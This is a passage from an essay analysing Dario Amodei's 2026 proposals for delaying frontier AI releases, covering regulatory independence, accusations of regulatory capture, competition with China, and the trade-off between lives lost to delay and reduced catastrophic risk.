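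All three bills give the power to a department that also promotes American business. If the government owned shares in the developer, the commerce secretary would have another reason to delay using that power. An agency with its own budget and a head whom the president could not easily dismiss would be more independent, much as Japan's nuclear regulator became after Fukushima.

### Regulatory capture

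Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulations to suit itself, for example by making them too expensive for new competitors to follow. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of this. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest proposals had a chilly reception outside the company.

Critics gained better evidence in October, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already was.

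Amodei's November plan is harder to explain as self-interest. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate but agrees with Amodei on both points. However, the plan is set out in an essay and Congress will vote on a bill, so the October draft is a reason to read Anthropic's next draft closely.

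### Rivals abroad

Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 percent of that lead if every American developer did the same. Three 60-day waits could use up all of a six-month lead, unless work on older models made up some of the time.

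Supporters of the American supersonic airliner made a similar argument, and the country lost that race without much harm because few people wanted the product. AI has paying customers and military uses, so falling behind could do much more harm. Amodei therefore wants the United States to extend its lead by tightening export controls, and to coordinate with China on safety. If China also slowed down, the waits would not shrink the American lead.

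### Forgone benefits

Delay also postpones whatever good AI would do. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

If AI would save 5 million lives a year, for example, a three-month delay would mean 1.25 million more deaths. But if AI could cause a disaster that kills all 8 billion people, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the probability of that disaster by more than about 0.016 percentage points. If the worst outcome would kill 80 million people, the delay would need to reduce its probability by about 1.6 percentage points.

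The benefit of waiting therefore depends largely on whether developers use the time to make their models safer. Häggström thinks slowing down cannot avert the danger. He compares Amodei's plan to slowing down slightly while driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop the car.
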